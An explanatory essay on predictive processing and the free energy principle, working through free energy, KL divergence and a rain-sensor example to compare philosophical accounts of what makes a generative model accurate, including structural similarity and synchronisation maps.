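# Predictive processing and the accuracy of generative models: how close to the world is close enough

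## What predictive processing says, and what it leaves open about accuracy

Predictive processing is a theory of how minds and brains work, with roots in neuroscience, machine learning and philosophy. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts the signals arriving from the senses and from inside the body, and compares its predictions with the actual signals. The mismatch is called the prediction error. When the error is large, the brain revises its estimate of what caused the signal until the prediction fits. On this account, perception is this process of fitting predictions to signals, and proponents extend the same scheme to learning and action.

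The idea is old. Hermann von Helmholtz argued in 1867 that people perceive only the excitation of their nerves, and that they reach outer objects by something like an unconscious inference from effect to cause. In *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, a primer on the theory, Wiese and Metzinger (2017) quote him alongside a more recent image from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a person locked in the control room of a giant robot must steer it through a dangerous world using only its sensor readings. Not every proponent accepts that the brain is this cut off from the world, and Wiese and Metzinger call the claim controversial.

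The brain has to infer causes from their effects, which is hard because different causes can have the same effect. A small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the retina. It is easier to work out what image a given object would cast. According to predictive processing, the brain therefore starts with a guess based on what it already takes to be likely, predicts the input, and uses the error to improve the guess. It does this at many levels at once, with higher levels tracking larger and slower-changing features of the scene. It also weights each error by its precision, the inverse of the signal's variance, so a noisy signal, such as shapes seen in fog, changes the estimate less than a clean one.

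Philosophers call a perception or a model veridical if it is accurate about the world. The mathematics of predictive processing does not settle what a model that exists only to predict must get right to be veridical. The answer is far from obvious, though it is natural to suppose that a brain that predicts its input well must have got the world right.

### The world's process and the agent's model

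The *generative process* is whatever in the world produces an agent's sensory input, including how the world responds to the agent's actions. The *generative model* is a joint probability distribution over observations and their supposed hidden causes, which theorists ascribe to the agent and use to explain its predictions. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026), a modelling study of navigation, draws the usual distinction between a model that encodes a belief about how hidden states and actions lead to outcomes and a process that consists of the physical events generating those outcomes.

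Much of the literature writes both in the same mathematical form, a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai, in *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025), define a POMDP as a list of five items, (S, A, T, O, M):

- S is a set of states and A a set of actions.
- T is the transition map. Given the current state and action, it assigns a probability to each possible next state, p(s′ | s, a).
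- O is a set of observations.
- M is the observation map. Given the current state, it assigns a probability to each observation, p(o | s).

The process is "partially observable" because the agent receives o but never s, which is why s is called the hidden state. It is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action. In other fields a POMDP also includes rewards, but researchers in predictive processing usually leave them out and describe an agent's goals as observations or states that it expects or prefers.

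The process and the model share a form, but that does not make the model a copy of the process. Two POMDPs can have the same five kinds of item and differ in every one of them, including which hidden states they contain. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) nonetheless describes the model as a more or less accurate "replica" of the environment's POMDP.

One further definition concerns the boundary between agent and world. A Markov blanket is a set of variables, usually read as the agent's sensors and effectors, that screens the inside off from the outside: once the state of the blanket is known, the internal states carry no further information about the external ones, or the other way round. With μ for internal states, η for external states and b for the blanket,

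p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b).

In *Five Fristonian Formulae*, Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025) use this partition to state the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. This is the much broader claim that anything with such a boundary, from an organelle to a society, behaves as if it were minimising the quantity defined next.

### Surprisal, divergence and free energy

The surprisal of an observation is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives it, −ln p(o), and is measured in nats. An event that is certain has a surprisal of zero, an event with probability one half has 0.693, and an event with probability one in a hundred has about 4.6. The probability p(o) is called the model evidence, so low surprisal means high evidence. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy uses the term "self-evidencing" for the way an agent gathers evidence for its own model through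 perception and action.

Bayes' rule gives the belief about hidden states that an agent with a given model ought to hold after an observation. This is the exact posterior, p(s | o) = p(s, o) / p(o). Computing p(o) requires summing p(s, o) over every possible combination of hidden causes, and a hundred causes that are each either present or absent have about 10³⁰ combinations. The agent therefore uses an approximate posterior, q(s), which it can adjust. Some authors call it the recognition density.

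Adjusting q towards the exact posterior requires a measure of how far off it is. The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence does this:

KL(q || p) = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s)],

where the sum runs over all states. It measures how badly one distribution stands in for another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since KL(q || p) and KL(p || q) generally differ.

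Variational free energy compares q with the model's joint distribution, which the agent can evaluate without knowing p(o):

F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s, o)].

Now replace p(s, o) by p(s | o) p(o), which is the same thing. The logarithm of the product splits in two:

F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s | o)] − ln p(o) Σ q(s).

The first sum is the divergence of q from the exact posterior. The probabilities in q add up to one, so the second term is just the surprisal:

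F = KL(q || p(s | o)) − ln p(o).

Free energy is thus surprisal plus a penalty for how far q is from the model's posterior. The penalty is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprisal, and the two are equal exactly when q equals the posterior.

Linking free energy to prediction error requires the extra assumption that bell curves describe both the noise in the signal and the agent's uncertainty. The surprisal of an input given a state then grows with the squared difference between the actual and predicted input, multiplied by the precision. Wiese and Metzinger explain that minimising free energy then amounts to minimising precision-weighted prediction error.

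*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) splits free energy in a second way, as the sum of KL(q || p(s)), the divergence of q from the prior, and the average of −ln p(o | s) under q. The literature calls these terms "complexity" and "accuracy". Accuracy in this sense measures how well the agent's current beliefs account for the observation according to its own model, so an agent can do very well on it and still be wrong about the world.

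Every p in the derivation belongs to the model, and none describes the generative process. In *Forced Friends*, Radomski and Dołęga (2024) are careful to say that the hidden variable is "typically interpreted" as a state of the external world. That interpretation may be a good one, but it is an addition to the mathematics.

### An agent that infers rain

Suppose an agent has one sensor, which reads wet or dry, and uses it to infer one hidden state, whether it is raining. Its model gives rain a prior probability of 0.5 and a wet reading a probability of 0.9 in rain and 0.1 otherwise. Each reading comes from a new day, and each day's weather is independent of the weather on other days.

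The sensor reads wet. The model's joint probability for rain and a wet reading is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and for no rain and a wet reading it is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. These sum to p(wet) = 0.5, so the wet reading has a surprisal of 0.693 nats. The exact posterior for rain is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.

Suppose the agent's first attempt at a belief is q = (0.7, 0.3), that is, 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for no rain. Its free energy is

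0.7 ln (0.7 / 0.45) + 0.3 ln (0.3 / 0.05) ≈ 0.847.

Surprisal accounts for 0.693 of this, and the divergence of q from the exact posterior accounts for the other 0.154. Moving q to (0.9, 0.1) removes the divergence and lowers free energy to 0.693, the minimum over all q. As Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) explain in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, changing q cannot reduce the surprisal because p(o) does not depend on q.

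Now suppose that it actually rains on 20% of days and that the sensor works as modelled. A wet reading then occurs with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and it is raining on 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%, of the days with a wet reading. The agent is 90% confident of rain when it should be about 69% confident, even though it has minimised its free energy perfectly for that observation.

| | The agent's model | The world, or a model that matches it |
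|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Wet reading in rain | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wet reading without rain | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wet readings overall | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Rain, given a wet reading | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| Surprisal of a wet reading (nats) | 0.693 | 1.347 |
| Average surprisal of the actual readings (nats) | 0.693 | 0.573 |

If the agent held the correct belief, with q at (0.69, 0.31), its free energy under its own model would be about 0.857, well above the minimum. Its first attempt, 0.7 for rain, was almost exactly right, but minimising free energy moved the agent away from it. Comparing models on a single reading doesn't identify the accurate one either. An agent whose model matched the world would find a wet reading more surprising than this agent does, 1.347 nats against 0.693, because wet readings are in fact unusual.

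This is the difference between inference within a model and the model's accuracy. Inference fits q to whatever posterior the model implies. In describing the view that the brain works by Bayesian inference, Kenny writes that posterior beliefs "are what we think of as reality". If so, a brain with a bad prior and flawless inference would have a distorted reality, and its free energy that day would show no sign of the problem.

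### What learning and action add

The agent can revise its prior. Its model implies that half of all readings will be wet, but over a few months only about 26% are. Average surprisal is 0.693 nats per reading under the agent's model and would be 0.573 under a model that matched the world. Over a hundred readings, 26 of them wet, this difference of 0.12 nats per reading adds up to 12 nats, which favours the matching model by odds of more than 100,000 to one.

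Learning means changing the model's parameters to close such a gap. Kenny shows that minimising the divergence of the observed frequencies from the model's probabilities, KL(data || model), is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, the standard statistical method of choosing the parameters that make the data most probable. Here the model's probability of a wet reading is 0.1 + 0.8r, where r is the prior for rain. Setting this to 0.26 gives r = 0.2.

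The agent can arrive at a prior close to 0.2 without ever observing the weather. It calculates its belief in rain after each reading, uses the average of those beliefs as its new prior, and goes through the readings again. The first pass gives 0.26 × 0.9 + 0.74 × 0.1 ≈ 0.31, and further passes give 0.24, 0.22 and 0.21, approaching 0.2. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, describe a similar kind of learning in their simulated agents, in which experience gradually brings the model's transition and observation maps closer to those of the environment.

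So learning can correct a model, which is a real reply to the objection that free energy minimisation is mere self-confirmation. But in the example, learning corrected the prior because the rest of the model was already right. Suppose the agent had instead kept its prior of 0.5 and concluded that the sensor reads wet on only 42% of rainy days. That model also implies wet readings 26% of the time (0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.1). It gives every possible series of readings the same probability as the true model, so no amount of this kind of data will count against it. After a wet reading, it gives rain a probability of 81%.

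Active inference extends predictive processing to agents that also reduce free energy by acting, so that their predictions come true. On this view, reaching for a cup starts with a prediction of the sensations of reaching, which reflexes then fulfil. Unlike inference, action can change the observation and therefore the surprisal, but this can make the agent's model less accurate. Suppose the rain agent has learnt the right prior, so that a wet reading has a surprisal of 1.347 nats and a dry one only 0.301. If it seals the sensor in a box where it always reads dry, its average surprisal falls from 0.573 to 0.301, but its model, which still gives wet readings a probability of 26%, is now wrong. Active inference can partly address this problem. Tschantz and colleagues describe agents that choose actions for the information they expect to gain as well as for the observations they prefer, and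 a boxed sensor yields no information. How much this deters the agent from boxing the sensor depends on how strongly it prefers dry readings.

Baltieri and colleagues conclude that minimising free energy does not settle how the generative model should relate to the generative process. They do think that if the model is wrong in a way that matters, free energy will not fall to a satisfactory level and the agent will need a different model, perhaps with variables added or removed. That seems right, but the agent with the misjudged sensor shows that a model can reach the lowest available average surprisal and still mislead about the weather. Baltieri and colleagues require only that the model be "close enough" to the process for the agent to achieve what it prefers, which leaves open what closeness consists in.

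There are five main views on how an agent's model must relate to the world. The first is that the model must share the world's causal structure, so that its parts are related in the same way as the things they stand for. The second requires synchrony, meaning that the agent's internal states come to change in step with the states of its surroundings. The third is that the model must be useful for action but need not describe the environment as it is. *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing*, by Andy Clark, associates this approach with "frugal predictions for the control of action". The fourth is that the model and the world must produce the same observations over time, whatever their inner structure. The fifth is that the model need not have any such relation to the world, because the model belongs to the scientist who describes the agent.

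## Accuracy as shared causal structure

Perhaps the most natural answer is that a generative model is accurate to the degree that its parts are related to one another in the same way as the causes of the agent's sensory input. If clouds make rain more likely and rain makes a sensor read wet, an accurate model has variables for clouds, rain and the reading, with matching dependencies between them. The variables need not resemble clouds or rain in any other way. Clark and Hohwy both described the brain's model in roughly these terms in 2013, and the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski then worked out what the idea involves.

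### Generative models as maps

Gładziejewski (2015), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, starts from a complaint by the philosopher William Ramsey that cognitive scientists call almost anything between a stimulus and a response a "representation". Ramsey challenges them to show that the thing in question really does a representation's job. Gładziejewski takes something that nobody doubts is a representation, a map, and lists what it does for its user:

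- It represents the terrain by sharing its structure.
- It guides its user's actions.
- It is detachable, meaning that people can use it without direct contact with the terrain. A driver uses a navigation screen to prepare for a turn that is still out of sight, and someone in Europe can study a map of Tokyo.
- It allows its user to detect errors. Nobody needs a helicopter for this, because a person who keeps missing turnings has evidence that something is wrong.

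He argues that a generative model predicts sensory input before it arrives, that these predictions guide the agent's actions, and that failed predictions reveal the model's errors.

Gładziejewski defines the similarity in terms of relations, following the philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie. Two systems resemble each other structurally if at least some objects and some relations in one correspond one-to-one to objects and relations in the other, and corresponding objects stand in corresponding relations. For example, if point A′ on a map is closer to B′ than to C′, building A is closer to building B than to building C.

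Structural similarity is easy to find, since almost any two things share some pattern of relations. Gładziejewski therefore requires the similarity to be exploitable, meaning that the user's success must depend, and not by accident, on how far the similarity holds. Even exploitable similarity is not enough. A key opens a lock because its shape matches the lock's, but nobody thinks that the key represents the lock. He answers that a representation needs all four features.

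A generative model's similarity to the world has to lie in its probabilities, because the model is not laid out in space like the world. Its likelihoods, the probabilities it gives to sensory signals under each hidden cause, should match how often real causes produce those signals. Tigers, for example, tend to produce roars and the sight of black stripes on orange. Its dynamics should match how causes affect one another over time, including what people do when they meet a tiger. Its priors should match how common each cause is, so an agent in tiger country should expect tigers more than plush toys of tigers. In a POMDP, the likelihoods are the observation map and the dynamics are the transition map. The rain agent had the right likelihoods but the wrong prior, since it expected rain on half of all days and it rained on a fifth of them.

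The best reason to equate this similarity with accuracy is that it explains success. An agent that mistakes a live tiger for a plush one may survive the mistake once, but over many encounters its predictions and actions will be worse than those of an agent with a better model. Shared structure would also explain how animals cope with new situations. *From representations in predictive processing to degrees of representational features* (Rutar, Wiese and Kwisthout 2022) describes an experiment in which Edward Tolman taught rats a roundabout route to a goal and then blocked it. The rats immediately switched to a more direct path, which a habit of turning left or right would not have produced. Some attempts to replicate the result have failed, but researchers have since found that cells in the rat's hippocampus that normally fire at one place also fire elsewhere, especially when the animal rests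 or has to choose where to go.

Gładziejewski expects generative models to be selective and idealised rather than complete copies of the world, just as a tourist needs a less detailed map than an architect and would find the architect's map confusing. He expects the models to cover the part of the environment that matters for what the organism does. Daniel Williams develops this idea into a pragmatic reading of predictive processing.

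### Two measures of misrepresentation

Kiefer and Hohwy (2017), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, try to quantify this idea. They first consider the KL divergence between the inputs that a network's model would generate and the inputs that the environment produces, a measure proposed by Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski in 1983. For the rain agent with the wrong prior, the divergence is 0.12 nats, which is how much higher its average surprisal is than that of a model that matches the world. Kiefer and Hohwy call this measure at best a proxy, because it doesn't measure the model's internal structure, and different causal structures could in principle produce the same inputs.

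They propose two measures of their own. Write h for a hypothesis about hidden causes and e for the sensory evidence. Internal misrepresentation is

KL(q(h) || p(h | e)),

which is the penalty that free energy adds to surprisal. After a wet reading, it is zero once the rain agent has matched its belief to its model's posterior, (0.9, 0.1). Kiefer and Hohwy say that this measure is accessible from the "animal's perspective", since both distributions belong to the agent, and that the agent can therefore use it in learning.

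Objective misrepresentation compares the model with the world. Let c(h) be the distribution that the world's own causes determine. The measure is

KL(p(h | e) || c(h)).

It really does rain on about 69% of the days with a wet reading, so c is (0.692, 0.308) and the measure comes to

0.9 ln (0.9 / 0.692) + 0.1 ln (0.1 / 0.308) ≈ 0.236 − 0.112 = 0.124 nats.

An outside observer could calculate this in principle. In practice, as Kiefer and Hohwy admit, c is hard to find out.

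Neither measure, nor their sum, compares the agent's actual belief with the world. The agent's first guess, (0.7, 0.3), diverged from c by only about 0.0001 nats, yet at that point the agent's internal misrepresentation was 0.154 nats and its objective misrepresentation was 0.124 nats. The objective misrepresentation is the same for any q, because q does not appear in its formula.

Kiefer and Hohwy conclude that, as the model learns, the internal measure is "very likely over time to track the external one", because the signals that correct the model come from the world. As a test of this claim, the table compares the measures for three versions of the rain agent, each of which infers flawlessly from its model. One has the wrong prior. Another is the agent that kept this prior and wrongly concluded that its sensor reads wet on only 42% of rainy days. The third has a model that matches the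 world.

| | Wrong prior | Misjudged sensor | Matching model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in rain after a wet reading | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Belief in rain after a dry reading | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Internal misrepresentation (nats) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Objective misrepresentation, wet reading (nats) | 0.124 | 0.034 | 0 |
| Objective misrepresentation, dry reading (nats) | 0.061 | 0.762 | 0 |
| Average surprisal of the readings (nats) | 0.693 | 0.573 | 0.573 |

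The internal measure is zero in every column because it covers only inference. Average surprisal is a better candidate, and it separates the agent with the wrong prior from the other two. But the agent with the misjudged sensor predicts as well as the agent with the matching model, even though learning to predict better took it further from the truth. Averaged over all days, its objective misrepresentation is more than seven times that of the agent with the wrong prior.

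The example also counts against an argument that Gładziejewski reports from an anonymous reviewer, that minimising prediction error necessarily makes a model's structure match the world's. Kiefer and Hohwy make the weaker claim that a mismatch is unlikely, and they have a reasonable defence. Unlike an agent with one sensor and two possible readings, a brain combines several senses over many years, and every additional signal can rule out some wrong models.

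### Wrong maps and wrong places on the map

Gładziejewski distinguishes two kinds of error, and Kiefer and Hohwy adopt the distinction. A model can have the wrong structure, or an agent with a good model can settle on a false hypothesis within it. In Gładziejewski's example, a person can get lost in New York because her map is bad, or because she has a perfect map but thinks she is in Upper Manhattan when she is in Brooklyn. A failed action alone does not show which error occurred.

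Kiefer and Hohwy's objective measure applies to the structure of the model. They argue that it also measures false hypotheses on average, because an agent with a good model will usually pick the right hypothesis. But how often the agent does this also depends on the noise. In the rain example, 8 out of every 26 wet readings come on days without rain. An agent with the matching model that settles on "rain" after each wet reading is wrong on those days, even though its objective misrepresentation is zero.

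A model that lacks a distinction is harder to assess. Suppose an animal has one hypothesis, "dog-or-sheep", where people have two. Kiefer and Hohwy argue that the animal misrepresents the world, although it may seem merely ignorant because everything to which it applies the hypothesis is a dog or a sheep. In poor light, "dog-or-sheep" may explain a glimpse of a sheep as well as "sheep" would. But dogs and sheep behave differently, so over time an animal that cannot tell them apart will be surprised more often.

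Kiefer and Hohwy also assume that the animal describes each feature of a dog-or-sheep with a single bell curve. Suppose that dogs weigh about 20 kilograms and sheep about 80, each with a standard deviation of 5, and that they are equally common. The single curve that fits best peaks at 50 kilograms, a weight that practically no dog or sheep has. With that curve, the animal's surprisal averages about 1.1 nats more per creature than it would with a separate curve for each species. An agent with both concepts can think "it is a dog or it is a sheep" and expect a weight near either 20 or 80 kilograms. Kiefer and Hohwy conclude that there is no deep difference between ignorance and structural error, because both make the model diverge from the world. A model can also make the opposite error and draw a distinction that matches nothing in the world.

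This conclusion depends on the form of the animal's hypothesis. If the animal could use a curve with two peaks, the 1.1 nats would disappear. Its ignorance would then worsen its predictions only if the later behaviour of dogs and sheep made a difference to its input. If that behaviour never affected the input, it's hard to see why the ignorance should count as error on an account that relies on prediction to find errors.

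The objective measure also penalizes missing and invented causes differently. In a world where half the animals are dogs and half are sheep, a model that gives every animal a 100% probability of being a dog has an objective misrepresentation of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A model that gives a 1% probability to a wolf where there are no wolves has an infinite objective misrepresentation, because c gives the wolf a probability of zero and the formula divides by it. Giving a small probability to a nonexistent cause therefore counts as infinitely worse than missing a common one entirely. Swapping p and c in the formula would reverse this ranking, and Kiefer and Hohwy do not defend the order they chose.

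### Detail and accuracy

Rutar and colleagues distinguish two ways in which structural similarity can vary by degree. A model can have more or fewer exploitable relations among its parts, and each part can take more or fewer values. They call the number of values "state space granularity". Their example is a pair of maps that show the same five cities in the same spatial relations, with darker colours for bigger cities. One map uses two shades and the other three. Only the map with three shades shows that a certain city is big without being among the biggest.

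They separate this level of detail from accuracy, which they define by how many relations the representation preserves correctly. A prediction that a friend will order green jasmine tea is detailed, but it is wrong if the friend orders black tea with vanilla. The prediction "tea" has little detail but is entirely accurate in that case.

This seems to contradict Kiefer and Hohwy, who treat the coarse "dog-or-sheep" as a misrepresentation. The cases differ, though, because the person who predicts "tea" knows about green and black tea and has chosen not to commit to either, whereas the animal has no finer categories. Rutar and colleagues do show that more detail is not always better. A car's warning system should report distances finely when the driver is parking, but the same detail would distract the driver on a motorway. They also cite a proposal that psychedelic drugs make the brain's predictions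 too specific, so that large errors persist and objects seem to keep changing shape. They acknowledge that there is little evidence yet on how the brain regulates detail.

### When the model and the world have different variables

A more basic limitation of the objective measure is that it is defined only if the model and the world share their variables, because a KL divergence compares two distributions over the same set of possibilities. In the rain example they do, since the states rain and no rain describe both. Suppose instead that the agent sorted days into gloomy and bright, and that some rainy days were bright and some dry days gloomy. Its model would assign a probability to gloomy days, but c, as a distribution over rain and no rain, would not, so the divergence would be undefined.

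Kiefer and Hohwy in effect concede this by provisionally requiring a homomorphism between the world's causal graph and the model's before any degree of similarity can hold. A graph here is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects. A homomorphism is a rule f that assigns each variable in one graph to a variable in the other, so that whenever an arrow runs from x to y, an arrow also runs from f(x) to f(y). The rule can assign several variables to the same one, so "dog" and "sheep" in the world's graph can both go to "animal" in the model's.

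Such a rule can supply the missing translation. If only one creature is present at a time, the world's probability for "animal" is the sum of its probabilities for "dog" and "sheep". But a model with only the hypothesis "animal" can match that sum exactly and get a perfect score, although Kiefer and Hohwy say such a model misrepresents the world. A model for which no homomorphism exists gets no score, though one would expect a bad score.

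A homomorphism can also be too easy to find. A graph in which black bile causes fever maps perfectly onto one in which bacteria cause fever, since each consists of one arrow. Rutar and colleagues connect this kind of difficulty with a problem that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928. If an observer may choose any correspondence and any relations, almost any system will share the structure of any other with enough parts. Like Gładziejewski, they respond by counting only relations that the user can exploit. For someone who cannot read contour lines, a map with them is no better a guide to the hills than a map without them. The restriction is sensible, but it makes the degree of similarity depend on what the agent can do with the model as well as on the model and the world.

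### Whether brains have the required structure

The argument so far has assumed that something in the brain has the structure in question. Facchin (2021), in *Are generative models structural representations*, argues that nobody has shown this. Gładziejewski's case relies on writing a generative model as a Bayesian network, a graph of variables and their dependencies, which shares the structure of whatever it depicts. Facchin accepts this but points out that such a graph is a mathematical object. A structural representation has to be a physical thing, like a sheet of paper or a pattern of nerve activity, because only physical things can steer behaviour. Showing that the graph shares the world's structure therefore does not show that the brain does.

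Facchin considers five ways defenders might try to close the gap. Neuroscientists have mapped some of these graphs onto the cortex, but he replies that the graphs show how the brain passes messages and do not depict anything outside it. Artificial neural networks can learn generative models, but they store each item across many connection weights, and each weight helps store many items, so the one-to-one correspondence fails. Friston has suggested that the brain has separate pathways for what an object is and where it is because these are independent in the world. Facchin grants the similarity, but says that it makes the whole brain a single representation of the whole world, and the brain can never be detached from the world. A model's usefulness also does not prove that the machinery running it shares its structure, since an ordinary computer can run a generative model using arbitrary symbols.

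In the remaining proposal, as Facchin reads it, Kiefer and Hohwy treat patterns of neural activity as the nodes of the graph and the causal influences between patterns as its arrows. He objects that this again involves the whole brain, and that if the influences are part of the map, they cannot also be inferences that the brain performs on the map. He adds that Kiefer and Hohwy let each part get its content from its role in the network, so similarity does not help determine content. They would deny this because, in their view, the relevant roles are inferences such as the one from "it's raining" to "the street is wet". These inferences follow regularities in the world, so a network of them will resemble the world to the extent that the inferences are good.

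Their proposal also offers a way around the problem with weights. Facchin argues that weights must belong to the map because adjusting them makes the network more accurate. But adjusting a printer can make the maps it prints more accurate, and the printer is not part of the maps. If the weights determine how patterns of activity influence one another, those influences could mirror the world even though no single weight corresponds to anything in it. Whether they do so in real brains is an empirical question. Facchin claims only that the structural view is unjustified at present, not that it is false, and this seems fair.

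His objection counts more against the theory of representation than against the measure of accuracy. A weather model on an ordinary computer can be right or wrong about the causes of rain, whatever symbols the machine uses, and KL(p(h | e) || c(h)) compares probabilities regardless of their physical form. But then something other than shared structure must make p the brain's own model.

### Adding biological function

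Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, accept that structural resemblance explains what the brain's models represent, and use biological function to explain the content of the signals that pass between them. They draw on teleosemantics, a family of theories that base content on function, and particularly on Ruth Millikan's work. A device's function, in this sense, is an effect for which natural selection, learning or design has favoured it. If one device sends a signal, another adjusts its behaviour in response, and this helps them achieve a shared function, then the signal represents the state of the world that explains their success.

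In predictive processing, higher levels of the brain's hierarchy send predictions down, and lower levels send up prediction errors, which represent how far off the predictions were. Pain and Mann use the example of a rat that has learnt to press a lever for food. The rat's predictions are about the lever because their relation to the lever explains why the rat gets fed. These predictions also have the function of bringing about the lever press.

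This helps with the problem of arbitrary correspondences. Countless things in the world may share the structure of some part of the rat's brain, but its relation to most of them doesn't help explain how the rat gets its food. Function can therefore pick out which part of the world to check a model against, before anyone calculates a divergence.

Pain and Mann also claim, following Hohwy, that minimising prediction error amounts to representing the world accurately, because it maximises the mutual information between model and world. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. The three rain agents are also evidence against this claim. Each agent has one belief after a wet reading and another after a dry reading, so its beliefs reveal exactly as much about the weather as the readings do. That amount is about 0.248 nats for all three agents, but only the agent with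 the matching model has the right probabilities.

Function also fixes content only as finely as the animal's success requires. If dogs and sheep are equally dangerous to an animal, a warning signal that does not distinguish them may serve it as well as two separate signals. That signal has nothing wrong with it by the standard of function, but a model that lumps dogs and sheep together misrepresents the world by Kiefer and Hohwy's standard. Pain and Mann assign resemblance to models and function to signals, but this does not settle which standard we should use to judge whether the animal has got the world right.

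## Accuracy as synchrony between brain and world

A looser standard than structural similarity requires only that the agent's internal states change in step with the states of its surroundings. A bacterium contains nothing like a diagram of the water around it, but if the level of some chemical inside it rises and falls with the temperature outside, it tracks the temperature in some sense. Friston and several co-authors argue that anything with a Markov blanket that settles into a steady relationship with its environment will have internal states that change in step with the external ones and look as if they were inferring them.

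Writers on active inference use the word "synchrony" in two senses. Torresan and colleagues describe an agent's goal as synchronising its generative model with the generative process, meaning that it learns the right transition and observation probabilities. Friston claims that states inside the Markov blanket vary with states outside it. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* cites ten works that derive this second kind of synchrony from free energy minimisation, mainly by assuming that a "synchronisation map" exists.

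### The synchronisation map

Physicists speak of generalised synchrony when the state of one system is a function of the state of another, even if the two states look nothing alike. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, define a version of this for systems at steady state, meaning that the probabilities of their possible configurations no longer change. Each blanket state b has an expected external state E[η | b], which is the average of η over all the occasions on which the blanket is in state b. It also has an expected internal state E[μ | b]. The synchronisation map σ is a function that takes the expected internal state to the expected external state:

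σ(E[μ | b]) = E[η | b] for every b.

A synchronisation map from expected internal states to expected external states exists only if blanket states that share an expected internal state also share an expected external state. Suppose an animal has a light sensor on each side, and its internal state responds only to the total amount of light. A lamp on the left and a lamp on the right then produce the same expected internal state. No function of that state can determine which side the lamp is on, so there is no synchronisation map, even though the blanket may be valid.

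Da Costa and colleagues focus on the case where all the variables are jointly Gaussian (they follow a bell curve in several dimensions), so the expected states are linear functions of b. If the coefficients are chosen at random and there are at least as many internal variables as blanket variables, a map exists with probability one. With one variable of each kind, a map exists if the internal variable depends on the blanket at all, or if neither the internal nor the external variable does.

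In the bacterium, let η be the temperature of the water, b the state of the membrane and μ the level of the chemical inside, each measured as a departure from its usual value. Let b have a variance of 1, let η and μ each have a variance of 0.75, and let each have a covariance of 0.5 with b. These numbers come from an example that Da Costa and colleagues give, with the sign of b reversed. The expected states are

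E[η | b] = 0.5b and E[μ | b] = 0.5b.

When b is 2, both are 1, and when b is −1, both are −0.5. The synchronisation map is therefore σ(μ) = μ. More generally, with one variable of each kind, σ multiplies μ by cov(η, b) / cov(μ, b).

Da Costa and colleagues then assign each internal state a belief, which is a bell curve over external states centred on σ(μ) with the same width as the exact posterior. If the internal state is at its expected value, this belief equals the exact posterior, and free energy is as low as it can be for that blanket state. In their simulations of systems that start from an improbable blanket state, free energy averaged over many runs fell as the systems returned to their steady state, although it can rise briefly on the way.

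But the internal state is rarely at its expected value. For any given b, the temperature and the chemical level vary independently around their expected values, each with a variance of 0.5. So although the expected values map perfectly onto each other, the actual temperature and chemical level have a correlation of only one third. The membrane's correlation with the temperature is 0.58, so it predicts the water temperature better than anything inside the cell does.

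The beliefs are even less accurate. On average, the belief that the map assigns to the actual internal state diverges from the exact posterior by 0.5 nats. A belief of the same width fixed at the usual temperature would diverge by only 0.25 nats. So in this example, a bacterium that ignored its membrane would have more accurate beliefs than one "synchronised" with the water.

Averaging the internal states over three separate occurrences of the same blanket state removes the problem, reducing the divergence to about 0.17 nats. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) accept that the interpretation as inference emerges "only in expectation". They compare this averaging to the way neuroscientists average many recordings of a brain's response to a stimulus. That is a sensible way to study a brain, but an animal has to act on its internal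 state at the time.

### How little the map requires

Suppose the link between the bacterium's membrane and its interior becomes a hundred times weaker. The correlation between the temperature and the chemical drops to about 0.003, so the chemical carries practically no information about the water. An exact synchronisation map still exists, but it now multiplies the internal state by 100.

The outside world can also be far more complicated than the inside. If the blanket has one variable and a single internal variable responds to it, there is still a map, σ, from that internal variable to the expected values of a thousand external variables. σ contains all the information about how those thousand variables are related, but a theorist calculates it from the statistics of the whole system, and none of that information has to be in the bacterium. So the inside can be synchronized with the outside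 in this sense without being even a rough copy of it.

The rain agents also pass the test. Count rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so that the expected external state is 0.69 after a wet reading and 0.03 after a dry one. For the agent with the wrong prior, the map takes a belief of 0.90 to 0.69 and a belief of 0.10 to 0.03. For the agent with the misjudged sensor, it takes 0.81 to 0.69 and 0.39 to 0.03. Even an agent that became confident of dry weather whenever its sensor was wet, and of rain whenever it was dry, would have a synchronisation map. The map only requires the agent's states to differ consistently when the expected weather differs, so it corrects any error in the agent's beliefs that is always the same.

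This approach has trouble with inaccurate models for a deeper reason. Friston, Da Costa and Parr define the generative model as the steady-state distribution of external and blanket states, which gives their actual long-run frequencies. The rain agent's model therefore gives rain a probability of 0.2 because it rains on a fifth of days, even if the agent behaves as though it rained on half of them. Because the model is defined by these actual frequencies, it cannot be wrong about the world, and the only possible error is in how well the internal states track it.

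*A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* points out that the standard textbook on active inference (Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, 2022) allows that the hidden states in an agent's model "may or may not be isomorphic" to external states, meaning matched one to one with all relations preserved. The textbook also allows that some hidden states may not exist outside the agent at all. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the brain mirrors its environment, and the paper tries to do so by comparing the outputs of the model with those of the world.

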